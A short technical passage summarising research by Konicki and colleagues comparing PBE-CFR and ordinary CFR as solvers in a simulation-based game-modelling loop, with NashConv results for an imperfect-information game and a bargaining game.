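Konicki and colleagues did compare the two solvers, PBE-CFR and ordinary CFR, inside a larger program that builds a model of a complex game from simulations. The program solves its current model, trains new strategies against the solution, and adds them to the model. To judge the model, they computed an equilibrium of it with ordinary CFR and measured that profile's NashConv in the full game. In a game where player 2 cannot see player 1's current action, using PBE-CFR to guide the training mostly gave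 a lower NashConv than using CFR. In a bargaining game, neither solver was clearly better. They suggest that this is because most information sets in the bargaining models contained a single position, so beliefs made no difference there.
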